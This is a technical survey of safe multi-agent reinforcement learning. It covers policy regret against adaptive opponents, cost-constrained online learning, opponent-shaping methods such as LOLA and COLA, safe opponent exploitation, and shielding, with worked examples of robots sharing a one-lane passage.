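An opponent with unlimited memory can make one early choice decisive. Suppose a robot chooses between a left and a right aisle and earns 1 each time it gets through. A second robot watches only the first trip and treats one aisle as wrong. If the first robot picks that aisle, the second parks forever at the exit both aisles share. The first robot has no information at the start, and it picks one of the aisles with probability at least 1/2. Whatever learning method it uses, some opponent treats that aisle as the wrong one, and the robot then loses about T/2 in expected reward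 over T trips. Its external regret is zero, because neither aisle gets it through once the exit is blocked.

An opponent without any memory can also defeat sample-efficient learning if its behaviour changes from episode to episode. Nguyen-Tang and Arora consider one that switches among L policies, in an order fixed in advance, without disclosing which it is using. In a game built from S states and A learner actions, policy regret over T episodes is at least of order

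$$\sqrt{T\,(SA/L)^L}.$$

With S = L = 20 and A = 2, the factor $(SA/L)^L$ is about a million. This lower bound grows only like √T, but the learner needs about a million episodes before its regret per episode can become small.

Requiring the opponent to use the same response rule in every episode isn't enough either. In another of their constructions, the game passes through the same states whatever anyone does, and the learner earns a reward only if the opponent takes a certain action at the end, which it does only when the learner uses one secret policy. The opponent's responses to other policies give no clue about which policy that is, so the learner has to try them one by one. With 10 states, 10 steps and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies.

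### Consistent opponents

Nguyen-Tang and Arora rule out such secret policies by requiring the opponent to be *consistent*. If two of the learner's policies prescribe the same behaviour in some state at some step, the opponent must respond to both the same way in that state at that step. If the opponent remembers several policies, the condition applies to the whole remembered sequence. For an opponent that responds only to the current policy, the learner then needs to learn one response for each combination of step, state and action. In the last example, that is 200 responses instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

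Their first algorithm learns these responses along with the transition probabilities, and always tries the policy that looks best under the most favourable estimates consistent with the data. If the opponent has B actions and uses a fixed, consistent response rule, policy regret is at most of order

$$H^3S^2AB+\sqrt{H^5SA^2B\,T},$$

ignoring logarithms. In the example, with two actions for the opponent as well, this bound drops below the largest possible regret after about 150,000 episodes if we also ignore constant factors.

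When the opponent remembers the learner's last m policies, each change of policy affects the opponent's behaviour for several episodes. A second algorithm therefore changes policy rarely and discards the first m − 1 episodes after each change. Its regret also grows like √T, but the learner needs to know an upper limit on m. The regret bound is worse if some situations are very unlikely to arise, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora don't know whether this is avoidable.

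A self-interested opponent that plays optimally is not always consistent, although the claim that it must be is used to argue that consistency is natural. Suppose the opponent is at a fork whose left branch leads to the one-lane passage. If the learner starts to go more often at the passage, the opponent's best choice at the fork may change from left to right, even though the learner's policy at the fork has not changed. A consistent opponent cannot plan ahead in this way. Small departures from consistency add a term proportional to T to the regret bound.

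Many learning opponents are also excluded. Multiplicative weights adds up payoffs from all earlier rounds, so its memory has no limit. A learner whose steps shrink over time doesn't follow a fixed response rule, because the same recent experience affects it less and less. A learner that applies a fixed rule to a sliding window of recent policies could qualify if it also responds consistently.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends these results to learners that can't see the full state. The opponent must still follow a fixed response rule, but a smoothness condition replaces consistency. When the learner changes its policy, the opponent's response may change by at most a constant multiple of the difference between the two policies that is visible from the opponent's own observations. This rules out secret policies that trigger a completely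 different response. The learner's observations must also be informative enough for it to detect an error in its model of the world from a short run of them.

Arora's algorithm keeps one policy for a whole period so that the opponent's response can settle. The maximum period length doubles each time, but a period ends early if the data contradict the model behind the policy. Policy regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, and Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. An extension covers opponents with unlimited memory if the influence of old policies fades geometrically. This seems to describe many learners better than a sharp cut-off after m episodes, although the smoothness condition still applies.

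### Safety costs that depend on the opponent

The theorems on policy regret cover only reward. If the opponent's actions also affect a safety cost, even the simpler comparison with the opponent's recorded actions fails. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proves this with an example that amounts to the one-lane passage with a budget of 1/2 instead of 0.1, so that in the long run at most half of all meetings may end in a collision. The first robot earns 1 whenever it goes. If it waits, it earns 0 when the second robot also waits and loses 1 when the second robot goes.

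Let q be the share of meetings in which the second robot has gone. If the first robot had known q from the start, its best constant probability of going would have been 1 for q up to 1/2 and 1/(2q) above that. Its average reward in hindsight is then

$$r^*(q)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } q\le \tfrac12,\\[2pt] \tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{2q}-q & \text{if } q>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

The second robot can prevent any learner from reaching this reward. It goes at every meeting until the first robot's share of meetings in which it went, counted from the start, has fallen to 3/4. It then waits for the same number of meetings and repeats the cycle. The first robot can't stay above 3/4 indefinitely, because the second would then keep going and they would collide in more than 3/4 of meetings.

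Suppose the first phase lasts 100 meetings, in which the first robot goes 75 times and waits 25 times, for a total reward of 50. It then goes at all 100 meetings of the second phase and earns another 100, which brings its total to 150. If it had always gone, it would have earned 200, and its 100 collisions in 200 meetings would have used exactly the budget. Mannor and colleagues show that at the end of every cycle, the first robot has gone in at most 7/8 of all meetings. Its average reward is therefore at most 7/8, compared with 1 in hindsight, and this gap never closes.

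The robot has to decide how much to risk before it knows whether quieter meetings will follow. If it always goes in the first phase and the second robot never stops going, they collide at every meeting.

Mannor and colleagues also show that, with a single constraint, the reward a learner can guarantee is the largest convex function of q that never exceeds $r^*(q)$. In the example, this function is 1 − q, so at q = 1/2 the guaranteed reward is only 1/2. A strategy that achieves this guarantee makes *calibrated* forecasts of the opponent's actions, meaning that, for example, events forecast with probability 0.3 happen about 30 per cent of the time.

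The same theorem applies to the original budget of 0.1, with a reward of 1 for going and 0 for waiting. The hindsight reward is the smaller of 1 and 0.1/q. If the second robot has gone in a tenth of all meetings, the first could always have gone, for an average reward of 1, but it can guarantee at most 0.75. For example, q may be 0.2 in the first half of the meetings and 0 in the second. A careful robot goes with probability 0.5 in the first half and 1 in the second, which averages 0.75.

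Judging policies in hindsight can also give the wrong answer about which ones would have been safe, because it ignores how the opponent would have responded. For example, suppose the first robot has used p = 0.2 beside a robot that imitates it. Based on the second robot's recorded actions, p = 0.5 appears to meet the budget, but it would have exceeded the budget because the second robot would have copied it.

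### Small violations for a fraction of the reward

Later methods keep total violation small by accepting only a fraction of the best reward. The fraction depends on ρ, the margin by which some cautious policy meets the constraint in every round. Suppose that rewards are never negative and that no policy can exceed the budget by more than 1. A learner that uses the best policy with probability ρ/(1 + ρ) and the cautious one otherwise has an expected excess of at most

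$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot 1-\frac{1}{1+\rho}\cdot\rho=0,$$

however the costs change. It also earns at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward. The learner doesn't know the best policy in advance, but *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* reports that existing methods achieve this fraction, up to regret that grows more slowly than T. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (2024) proves that no method can guarantee a larger fraction in general if its total violation also has to grow more slowly than T.

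*A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) obtains a constant fraction of the best reward in problems with several states. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) gives a fraction of order ρ/(ρ + H) for episodes of H steps, with total violation of order √T. If ρ = 0.1 and H = 10, ρ/(ρ + H) is about 1 per cent.

At the passage, always waiting gives a margin of 0.1, so the guaranteed fraction is 1/11. A robot that keeps p at 0.1 does slightly better, since it earns at least a tenth of any possible reward and never exceeds the budget. But the learning methods can do much better when the costs follow a fixed distribution, and they don't need to know in advance whether the costs will. In that case, both total violation and regret against the full best reward grow more slowly than T.

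These guarantees also differ in how they add up violations. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) proves a bound on the strong total when costs follow a fixed distribution, but only on the weak total when an adversary chooses them.

### What a limit on the total permits

Most of this work limits only the total violation, which *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (2022) calls learning with *long-term constraints*. Suppose the strong total violation over K episodes is at most √K, which is 100 for 10,000 meetings at the passage. A meeting in which both robots are certain to go exceeds the budget of 0.1 by 0.9, so the limit permits 111 such meetings, and they could be the last 111. Over a million meetings, the permitted share falls from about 1.1 to 0.1 per cent, but the permitted number of near-certain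 collisions rises tenfold, to 1,111.

A bound on reward regret doesn't even limit the total violation. Suppose the first robot earns 1 each time it goes but loses 3 if it collides, and the second robot goes with probability 0.3 whatever the first does. Going then earns 0.1 on average, and waiting earns nothing. A robot that always goes has zero expected regret of either kind, but its expected cost is three times the budget.

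A learner can stay safe in every round if the opponent can't change the constraint. In Sridharan and Yoo's *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024), an adversary chooses the rewards and circumstances of each round, and the learner sees the circumstances before it acts. A fixed function that the learner doesn't know determines which actions are safe in those circumstances. The learner starts with some actions that it knows to be safe, and takes only actions that are safe under every version of the function that fits the data so far. With high probability, it never breaks the constraint, and for linear constraints its regret over T rounds grows like √T.

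This method could work at the passage if the second robot announced q before each meeting and kept to it, because the expected cost pq is a fixed function of p and q. If the second robot doesn't announce q, the highest safe p can change without warning from one meeting to the next, and the theorem doesn't apply.

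## Methods that anticipate the other agents' learning

In *learning-aware* methods, an agent that knows how the others learn predicts their next updates and accounts for its own influence on them. These methods can stop two learners from cycling and lead self-interested agents to cooperate, but they maximise payoffs and don't enforce a cost budget. In some games, anticipating the others' updates makes collisions more likely.

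### Differentiating through the other agent's next update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known of these methods, LOLA. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is a *naive learner*, one that follows the gradient of its own payoff as if nobody else were learning. Suppose each agent's policy has one parameter, θ₁ or θ₂, and the payoffs are V₁ and V₂. Agent 1 predicts that θ₂ will move by η times the other agent's gradient, and improves the payoff it expects after that move. Its update is

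$$\theta_1\leftarrow\theta_1+\alpha\Big[\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_1}+\eta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_2}\cdot\frac{\partial^2V_2}{\partial\theta_1\,\partial\theta_2}\Big].$$

Here α is agent 1's step size and η is the step size it assumes for agent 2. The added *shaping term* multiplies what agent 1 gains from a rise in θ₂ by agent 1's influence on agent 2's gradient.

With the payoffs xy and −xy, plain gradient steps spiral outwards. A LOLA learner that controls x predicts that y will fall by ηx, and its shaping term is −ηx. For the other learner, the term is −ηy. If both use LOLA, then

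$$x_{k+1}=(1-\alpha\eta)\,x_k+\alpha y_k,\qquad y_{k+1}=(1-\alpha\eta)\,y_k-\alpha x_k ,$$

and each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 − αη)² + α². With α = η = 0.1, this factor is 0.9901. The distance therefore shrinks by √0.9901 per step, to about 0.61 of its starting value after 100 steps, compared with 1.64 times that value without anticipation.

The learners converge only if

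$$\alpha<\frac{2\eta}{1+\eta^2}.$$

If α and η are equal, both must be below 1. If they differ, the assumed step size η must be at least slightly more than half the real step size α. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.04, the squared distance grows by 0.2 per cent per step, so the learners spiral outwards again, but more slowly.

If the second learner is naive and only the first uses LOLA, with α = η = 0.1, the pair circles the equilibrium indefinitely without getting closer, even though the first learner's model of the second is exactly right. The model can also be wrong because the second learner doesn't learn at all. If the second keeps y at 1, the first could raise its payoff without limit by increasing x, but LOLA stops at x = 10 because it allows for a response that the second never makes.

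Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA over 50 training runs on *matching pennies*, which has the same payoffs as the example of the inspection and delivery robots in two aisles. LOLA agents with exact gradients reached the equilibrium in 98.8 per cent of cases, and naive learners never did. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06, while naive learners averaged −1.98.

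In its basic form, LOLA needs the other agent's policy parameters, but Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates them from the other agent's observed actions. They used a game in which two agents collect coins and cooperate by leaving coins of the other's colour alone. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour when they knew each other's parameters, compared with only about 60 per cent when they had to estimate them.

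### Two agents that both anticipate

Each LOLA agent assumes that the other is a naive learner, which is false if both use LOLA. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed a game in which two LOLA agents do worse than two naive learners. Two riders on a tandem face opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y. They try to minimise the losses (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y respectively. Naive learners with small enough steps settle where x + y = 1, and their losses average zero. Each LOLA rider pedals harder to make the other ease off. With step sizes of 0.1, they end up at x + y = 4/3, and their losses average 4/9.

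Letcher and colleagues trace the problem to the shaping term. The LookAhead method also predicts the other agent's next step but treats the prediction as fixed, so it doesn't try to influence that step. LookAhead stays at the equilibria of the tandem game, but its agents mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma. *Stable opponent shaping* (SOS) starts from the LookAhead update and adds as much of the shaping term as two rules allow. The combined update must point broadly in LookAhead's direction, and the shaping term must shrink toward zero as the agents' gradients do.

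SOS converges to a *stable fixed point* if its steps are small enough and the agents start close enough to that point. A stable fixed point is roughly one where every agent's gradient is zero and small disturbances don't push the agents away. The convergence theorem also requires the matrix of second derivatives to be invertible. The tandem game fails this condition because its fixed points form a line, but SOS still reached an average loss of zero in that game across 300 runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, SOS learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA.

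Another possible repair is to correct the false assumption. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that the other is a LOLA agent, a third-order agent assumes a second-order one, and so on, but this sequence may not converge. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, instead train neural networks to find a pair of update rules in which each rule correctly predicts the other. For the payoffs xy and −xy, the only such pair of linear rules multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by

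$$\frac{1+\alpha^2}{(1+2\alpha^2)^2}$$

at each step, where α is both the real and the assumed step size. This is below 1 for every positive α. At α = 2, it is about 0.06, whereas LOLA and SOS diverge for any α above 1.

However, correct predictions don't solve the tandem problem. Willi and colleagues found a consistent pair of rules for α = 1 that moves both riders away from every stable fixed point. This disproved the hypothesis that LOLA's false assumption causes the failure. COLA also needs the other agent's payoff function, parameters and gradients, which a rival company is unlikely to disclose.

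### Anticipation at the passage

A problem similar to the tandem problem can cause collisions when two robots meet at the passage. Suppose each robot earns 1 for going and loses 5 in a collision. If they go with probabilities p and q, their expected payoffs are p − 5pq and q − 5pq. At p = q = 0.2, the expected loss from collisions cancels the reward for going, so naive learners stay there and collide with probability 0.04.

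LOLA robots exceed the budget because each raises its probability of going on the assumption that the other will give way. If the first robot raises p, going becomes less attractive to the second, and the first gains when the second waits. With α = η = 0.1, the shaping term adds 0.25p to the first robot's update and 0.25q to the second's. Both robots therefore move to 0.25, exceed the budget of 0.1 after four updates, and approach p = q = 0.4, where the expected cost is 0.16.

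If the LOLA robots start slightly apart, at 0.201 and 0.2, the gap grows until one always goes and the other always waits. That outcome is safe, but after seven of the updates leading to it, the robots run policies that exceed the cost budget. Naive learners that start at the same values also move apart, but their expected cost never rises above its initial level of about 0.04.

These figures use the original LOLA rule, which omits one part of the derivative. Later versions include it, which speeds up convergence in the xy example. In the passage example, two robots that start at exactly 0.2 and use the fuller rule raise their probabilities of going by 0.05 per update until both always go.

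Willi and colleagues report a similar result for Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. At high assumed step sizes, agents using SOS or the approximate form of LOLA crashed, while agents using COLA or an exact form of LOLA swerved. The convergence theorem for SOS doesn't rule out crashes, because it doesn't distinguish safe fixed points from unsafe ones.

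### Shaping without a model of the learning rule

LOLA accounts for only one future update and requires knowledge of how the other agent learns. As *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) explains, the M-FOS method from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) avoids both limitations. It treats the other agent's whole learning process as an environment. One step for the *meta-agent* is an entire episode of the game, after which the other agents update their policies. The meta-agent maximises its total reward over many such episodes and can learn by trial and error how its behaviour affects that of the other agents.

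*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) introduced Shaper, which uses a single policy whose memory spans episodes. The paper claims the first successful shaping in long games whose actions unfold over time. *LOQA* (2024) explicitly models the opponent but assumes that the opponent uses Q-learning.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derive an update called COALA-PG for agents whose opponents learn from batches of B parallel episodes. An action in one episode affects the opponent's next update, and that update affects all B episodes that follow. COALA-PG therefore credits the action with

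$$\frac1B\Big(\text{remaining reward in its own episode}+\text{reward in all later episodes of all }B\text{ runs}\Big).$$

M-FOS needs no higher derivatives and no access to the opponent's parameters. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it gives the current episode too much weight. In their experiments with the same memory-based policies, M-FOS agents ended up defecting.

The *Advantage Alignment* formula, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) attributes to Duque and colleagues, changes how an agent evaluates its actions. If $A^i_t$ is agent i's advantage from the joint action at step t, the formula replaces it with

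$$A^i_t+\beta\gamma\sum_{j\ne i}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\Big)A^j_t ,$$

where β sets the strength of shaping. If agent i has recently done better than expected, actions that benefit the others gain value. If it has done worse, actions that harm them gain value. This rewards reciprocity, but nothing in the formula excludes retaliation that causes an accident.

### Extortion and cooperation

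With a long planning horizon, early collisions can raise an agent's total payoff. Suppose the second robot at the passage is naive, starts at q = 1 and learns with a step size of 0.1, with one meeting per episode and the payoffs p − 5pq and q − 5pq. If the first robot always goes, q falls to 0.6, 0.2 and then 0. The first robot's expected payoffs in those four episodes are −4, −2, 0 and 1, and it then earns 1 per episode, so it recovers its losses within six episodes of the second robot giving way. A shaper with a long enough horizon would therefore prefer always going to waiting, which earns nothing, even though the first three episodes exceed the budget.

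Experiments confirm that learning-aware agents exploit naive ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, Meulemans and colleagues' agents learned *extortion*, in which the naive learner does best by cooperating but the extorter takes most of the gain. Naive agents don't always lose, though. In a game about cleaning a shared river and harvesting apples, they did more of the cleaning but earned more with a COALA-PG partner than with partners trained by the other methods.

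Meulemans and colleagues found that when two extorters meet, both learn to cooperate, since each one's policy rewards the other for cooperating. The result depends on whom the agents train with. Mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents cooperated, but groups of only learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection because no agent could any longer observe the others' learning. LOLA agents cooperated if they looked a few updates ahead, but if they looked many updates ahead, both kept trying to extort the other and their rewards fell.

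*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) obtained cooperation without separate naive learners or meta-agents. Its agents have memory-based policies and play a 100-step prisoner's dilemma. Each agent plays half its episodes against another learning agent and half against an opponent with randomly chosen fixed responses. The agents aren't told which opponent they face, so they learn to identify it and adapt within the episode. This quick adaptation makes them open to extortion, and their attempts to extort each other again turn into cooperation.

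Across ten random seeds, agents trained in this mixture learned to cooperate. They defected when Weis and colleagues revealed the opponent's identity or removed the fixed-response opponents from the mixture. Cooperation in these studies therefore depends on the training population as well as the learning method. An outsider at the passage was not part of that population, and these experiments do not bound what happens when one arrives.

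### Learning awareness with a cost budget

None of these methods includes an explicit cost constraint, and no established method seems to combine opponent shaping with one. A designer could subtract a penalty for collisions from the payoff, but LOLA still took the robots that lost 5 per collision over budget.

The other option is to add a cost budget to the meta-agent's problem. Meulemans and colleagues point out that shaping the other agents is a single-agent problem if their learning rules stay the same. The induced environment keeps changing, but the rule for those changes is part of a larger, fixed environment. Adding a budget would make this a CMDP whose hidden state includes the other agents' policy parameters.

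Such a constraint would have serious limitations. Each trial is a complete learning history of the other agents, so data take a long time to collect, and unsafe trials involve real collisions unless the designer has a simulator. If the budget is averaged over a whole history, a policy can meet it despite early violations. The robot that always goes causes 1.8 expected collisions in its first three episodes and none afterwards, so it meets an average budget of 0.1 collisions per episode over any history of at least 18 episodes. If the other agents are learning-aware too, their responses change as their own shaping policies improve, and the larger environment is no longer fixed.

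### Safety as a guaranteed payoff

An older line of research uses "safety" for something else: a payoff that never falls much below the *security value*. This is the payoff an agent can secure whatever the others do,

$$v_i=\max_{\pi_i}\min_{\pi_{-i}}V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

If a collision costs the first robot 5, its security value at the passage is 0, which it secures by always waiting.

*AWESOME*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, describes an algorithm whose name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium". The algorithm learns a best response while the other agents appear to use fixed policies, and returns to a precomputed equilibrium strategy when they appear to be changing. In every finite repeated game, it learns to play optimally against opponents that are or become stationary, and converges to a Nash equilibrium when all agents use it.

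These properties don't guarantee a minimum payoff. An equilibrium strategy secures the game's value in a two-player zero-sum game, but not in general. At the passage, one equilibrium has the first robot always go and the second always wait. If the first robot falls back on always going when it meets an outsider that goes half the time, they collide in half of all meetings, which makes the fallback more dangerous than the adaptive policy it replaces.

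In the mid-2000s, Powers and Shoham made a payoff floor an explicit requirement. They required a learner to earn nearly the best possible payoff against a chosen class of opponents, do nearly as well as a good equilibrium against copies of itself, and earn close to its security value (the floor) against everyone else. Chakraborty and Stone's CMLeS, from 2010, combines a similar floor with convergence in self-play and near-optimal play against opponents whose memory has a known limit. Foerster and colleagues note that learning agents in effect have unlimited memory. Such agents generally fall outside the class CMLeS can exploit, so it guarantees only the floor against them.

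### Risking only what the agent has won

A learner that always plays its security strategy is safe in this sense but can't take advantage of a weak opponent. Ganzfried and Sandholm showed in 2015 how to do so in repeated two-player zero-sum games without giving up the floor. The agent keeps an allowance k, which starts at zero. In round t, it plays the best response to its model of the opponent from among the strategies whose worst-case expected payoff is at least $v-k_t$. It then updates the allowance:

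$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u_t-v ,$$

where $u_t$ is the expected payoff of its strategy against the opponent's actual one. No round can cost more than the allowance, so k never becomes negative. Adding up the updates shows that the total expected payoff over T rounds is at least Tv. Lucky results don't count as winnings, because an agent could otherwise stake luck that it had no reason to expect again.

In the two-aisle game, suppose the inspection robot has an allowance of 0.4 and believes the delivery robot goes left with probability 0.7. The inspection robot can also go left with probability 0.7, since its worst case is then −0.4. If the belief is right, it gains 0.16 on average and the allowance rises to 0.56. If the delivery robot instead switches to always going right, the inspection robot loses 0.4 and must return to choosing each aisle with probability 0.5.

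However, the robot could never have built up that allowance in this game, because choosing each aisle with probability 0.5 earns exactly zero against every opponent. With k stuck at zero, the robot can never begin to exploit anyone. The rule helps only in games where some opponents make mistakes that benefit even a fully cautious player.

Later work relaxes the requirements or prices the risk differently:

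- *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) adapts the rule to large games in which the agent knows only an approximate equilibrium. It lowers the floor by the amount that a perfect opponent could gain from the approximation.
- *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) bounds the trade-off between gains from correct beliefs and losses from wrong ones when an agent mixes a safe strategy with a best response. In the two-aisle game, a weight of 0.3 on the best response gains 0.12 per round if the other robot goes left with probability 0.7, and risks losing 0.3.
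- *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) measures the worst case of each candidate strategy in the original game, so the measured risk doesn't depend on the agent's model of its opponent.

### From a payoff floor to a cost limit

A payoff floor limits cost only if the cost is part of the payoff. If a robot's payoff counts only deliveries, its security strategy may cause any number of collisions. Suppose instead that the payoff is reward minus λ times cost, and that the reward is at most $r_{\max}$ per round. An average payoff of at least v − ε then implies

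$$\text{average cost}\;\le\;\frac{r_{\max}-v+\varepsilon}{\lambda}.$$

At the passage, $r_{\max}=1$ and $v=0$. With $\lambda=5$ and $\varepsilon=0$, the floor allows an average cost of 0.2, which is twice the budget. To bring this down to the budget of 0.1, the designer needs $\lambda=10$, or $\lambda=11$ if $\varepsilon=0.1$.

Even then, the limit applies only to the average, so rewards from a long quiet period can offset a run of certain collisions, as they can under the weak measure of total violation.

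The bookkeeping of safe exploitation can also work directly on cost, with no price to choose. Let $b_t$ be 1 if the second robot goes at meeting t and 0 if it waits. The first robot again starts with an allowance of zero, chooses any $p_t\le\min\{1,\,k_t+0.1\}$, and updates

$$k_{t+1}=\min\{K,\;k_t+0.1-p_t\,b_t\}.$$

The allowance never becomes negative, so the expected number of collisions in T meetings is at most 0.1T. The cap K limits bursts, so any n consecutive meetings cause at most K + 0.1n expected collisions. The proof holds however the second robot learns, as long as the robots choose without seeing each other's current choice and the first robot observes afterwards whether the second went.

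If the second robot always goes, the first stays at p = 0.1, the same limit it must observe with an outsider. If the second is often absent, the first can use the budget it saves. Suppose K = 1, and the second robot returns after a long absence and goes every time, while the first always uses the highest permitted p. The expected cost is 1 at the first meeting, 0.2 at the second and 0.1 from then on. The long-run budget holds, but the robots are certain to collide at the first meeting.

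## Shields and safe sets that hold for any behaviour of the others

A robot with a collision allowance can keep its long-run average within that allowance alongside any other learner, yet still be certain to collide in a particular encounter. A shield can rule out collisions by blocking every action that might make one unavoidable. To identify those actions, the designer needs the true rule P for how the world responds to everyone's actions and a list of the actions physically available to the other agents. The calculation doesn't use the other agents' policies, so the guarantee holds however many times they update them.

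### Building a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) construct a shield by solving a game between an agent and its environment, where the environment may do anything that a model of it allows. A designer can therefore treat other agents as part of the environment.

Suppose the first robot takes two time steps to cross the passage, and the second robot, an outsider, can move at most one step closer to the passage per time step. Let k be the number of time steps the first robot still needs inside the passage (0 if it is outside). Let m be the fewest time steps in which the outsider could get inside (0 if it already is).

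1. A program translates the safety rule into an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that follows events and enters a failure state once they break the rule. For "the robots are never in the passage together", two states are enough.
2. The program combines the automaton with the model of the environment. In this case, the combined states are the pairs (k, m), and the failures are (2, 0) and (1, 0).
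3. The program deletes the failures and every state from which the environment could force one, by the same repeated deletion that yields a safe set. It deletes (2, 1), because the outsider could enter while the first robot still needs another step. It keeps (1, 1), because the first robot leaves just as the outsider arrives. The remaining states form the *winning region*.
4. In each remaining state, the shield blocks any action that could lead out of the region. If the first robot goes when the outsider is m steps away, the next state is (2, m − 1) at worst, which is in the region only if m is at least 3.

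The first robot may therefore go when the outsider is at least three steps away, and must otherwise wait. This rule is safe however often the outsider comes and whatever it learns. The minimum distance does depend on the outsider's top speed, and would be five steps if the outsider could cover two steps at a time.

Rules about timing need larger automata. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The inflow can reach 2 litres per second, so the shield stops the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. The combined game has 602 states.

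*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways to connect a shield to a learner. In *pre-shielding*, the agent chooses from a list of safe actions. In *post-shielding*, it chooses freely and the shield replaces unsafe choices. With post-shielding, the designer can penalise the agent for each replaced action, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. The shield must therefore stay on after training.

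The guarantee covers safety but not progress. An outsider that learns to stay two steps from the passage can make the shielded robot wait forever and so get sole use of the passage.

### Central and separate shields

A team of agents can share one shield. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) treats all the agents as a single player in the game. Its *central shield* checks each joint action and replaces any unsafe one with a safe one, changing as few agents' actions as possible. The guarantee holds for any policies the agents learn, but every agent must submit its action to the shield, so the method excludes agents outside the team.

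On four grid maps, two robots with a central shield had no collisions. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised the collision penalty instead of using a shield, independent learners still collided, and on two of the maps these learners stopped pursuing their targets.

The difficulty is again the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of robots. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues couldn't compute a central shield for more than two robots on these maps.

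Separate shields avoid the joint calculation at run time, but they can block joint actions that are safe. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only (1, 1) is unsafe and the team earns the most from (1, 0). A central shield allows all three safe pairs. If each agent's shield must be safe against every action of the other, neither agent may choose 1, because the other might choose it too. The team is left with only (0, 0) and cannot use (1, 0).

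Either shield alone would prevent (1, 1), so using both restricts a team unnecessarily. Using both is useful when the other agent is outside the team, because an agent that always chooses 0 is safe even if the other has no shield. A team can recover the lost action if its agents give each other guarantees about their behaviour. These guarantees can be mutual, or they can follow a fixed order in which each agent relies only on those before it, as in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024).

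### Splitting a central shield into local ones

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), split a central shield into local shields that need no communication while the agents act. For each situation, their algorithm starts with one safe joint action and tries to add actions for each agent in turn. It keeps a new action only if every resulting combination of allowed actions is safe.

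In the two-agent case, suppose the algorithm starts with (0, 0) and considers the first agent before the second. It can add the first agent's action 1, because (1, 0) is safe. It must then reject the second agent's action 1, because that would make (1, 1) possible. The local shields allow (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the team keeps its best action. If it had considered the second agent first, the team would have kept (0, 1) instead. The order gives one agent priority, and the proof requires the other to obey its own shield.

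Each local shield must also be able to track its internal state. The algorithm therefore rejects an action if it would leave an agent unable to tell from its observations which state the central shield would be in. This requires all the agents to observe the same safety-relevant information. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) set out to remove this restriction in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*.

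In a two-robot grid world, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the local shields allowed 22.07. In a second task, where the agents had momentum, the averages were 21.67 and 20.81. The local shields are stricter mainly when the robots are close together, so these averages understate how much they restrict the robots in those situations. On most maps the two kinds of shield led to similar returns, but on one map the average return was 82.0 with local shields and 89.0 with the central one. Neither kind allowed a violation in testing. In the momentum task, agents without a shield committed about 116 violations in 100 episodes when they started from random positions and couldn't observe their speeds.

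### Shields for regions and for groups

Splitting the central shield still requires computing it first. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues avoid this by giving each region of the map its own shield, which they call *factored shielding*. Before crossing a border, a robot requests to leave one shield and join another, and it stays where it is if either request is denied. Each shield covers a limited number of robots and accounts for the possibility that a robot can't leave.

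Four agents with these shields had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes on either of two navigation tasks. Without shields, the same learning algorithm caused about 207 collisions on one task and 14,419 on the other. However, the shields slow down traffic at borders. A shield has no information about whether the neighbouring shield will admit a departing robot, so it makes any robot behind wait until the first one has left.

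In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) instead start each agent with its own shield, which moves with the agent. When agents come close together, their shields merge into one that can check their joint actions, and the merged shield splits when they move apart. If all the agents gather in one place, the merged shield covers all of them and needs as much computation as a central shield. To build shields quickly enough, the method checks safety only k steps ahead.

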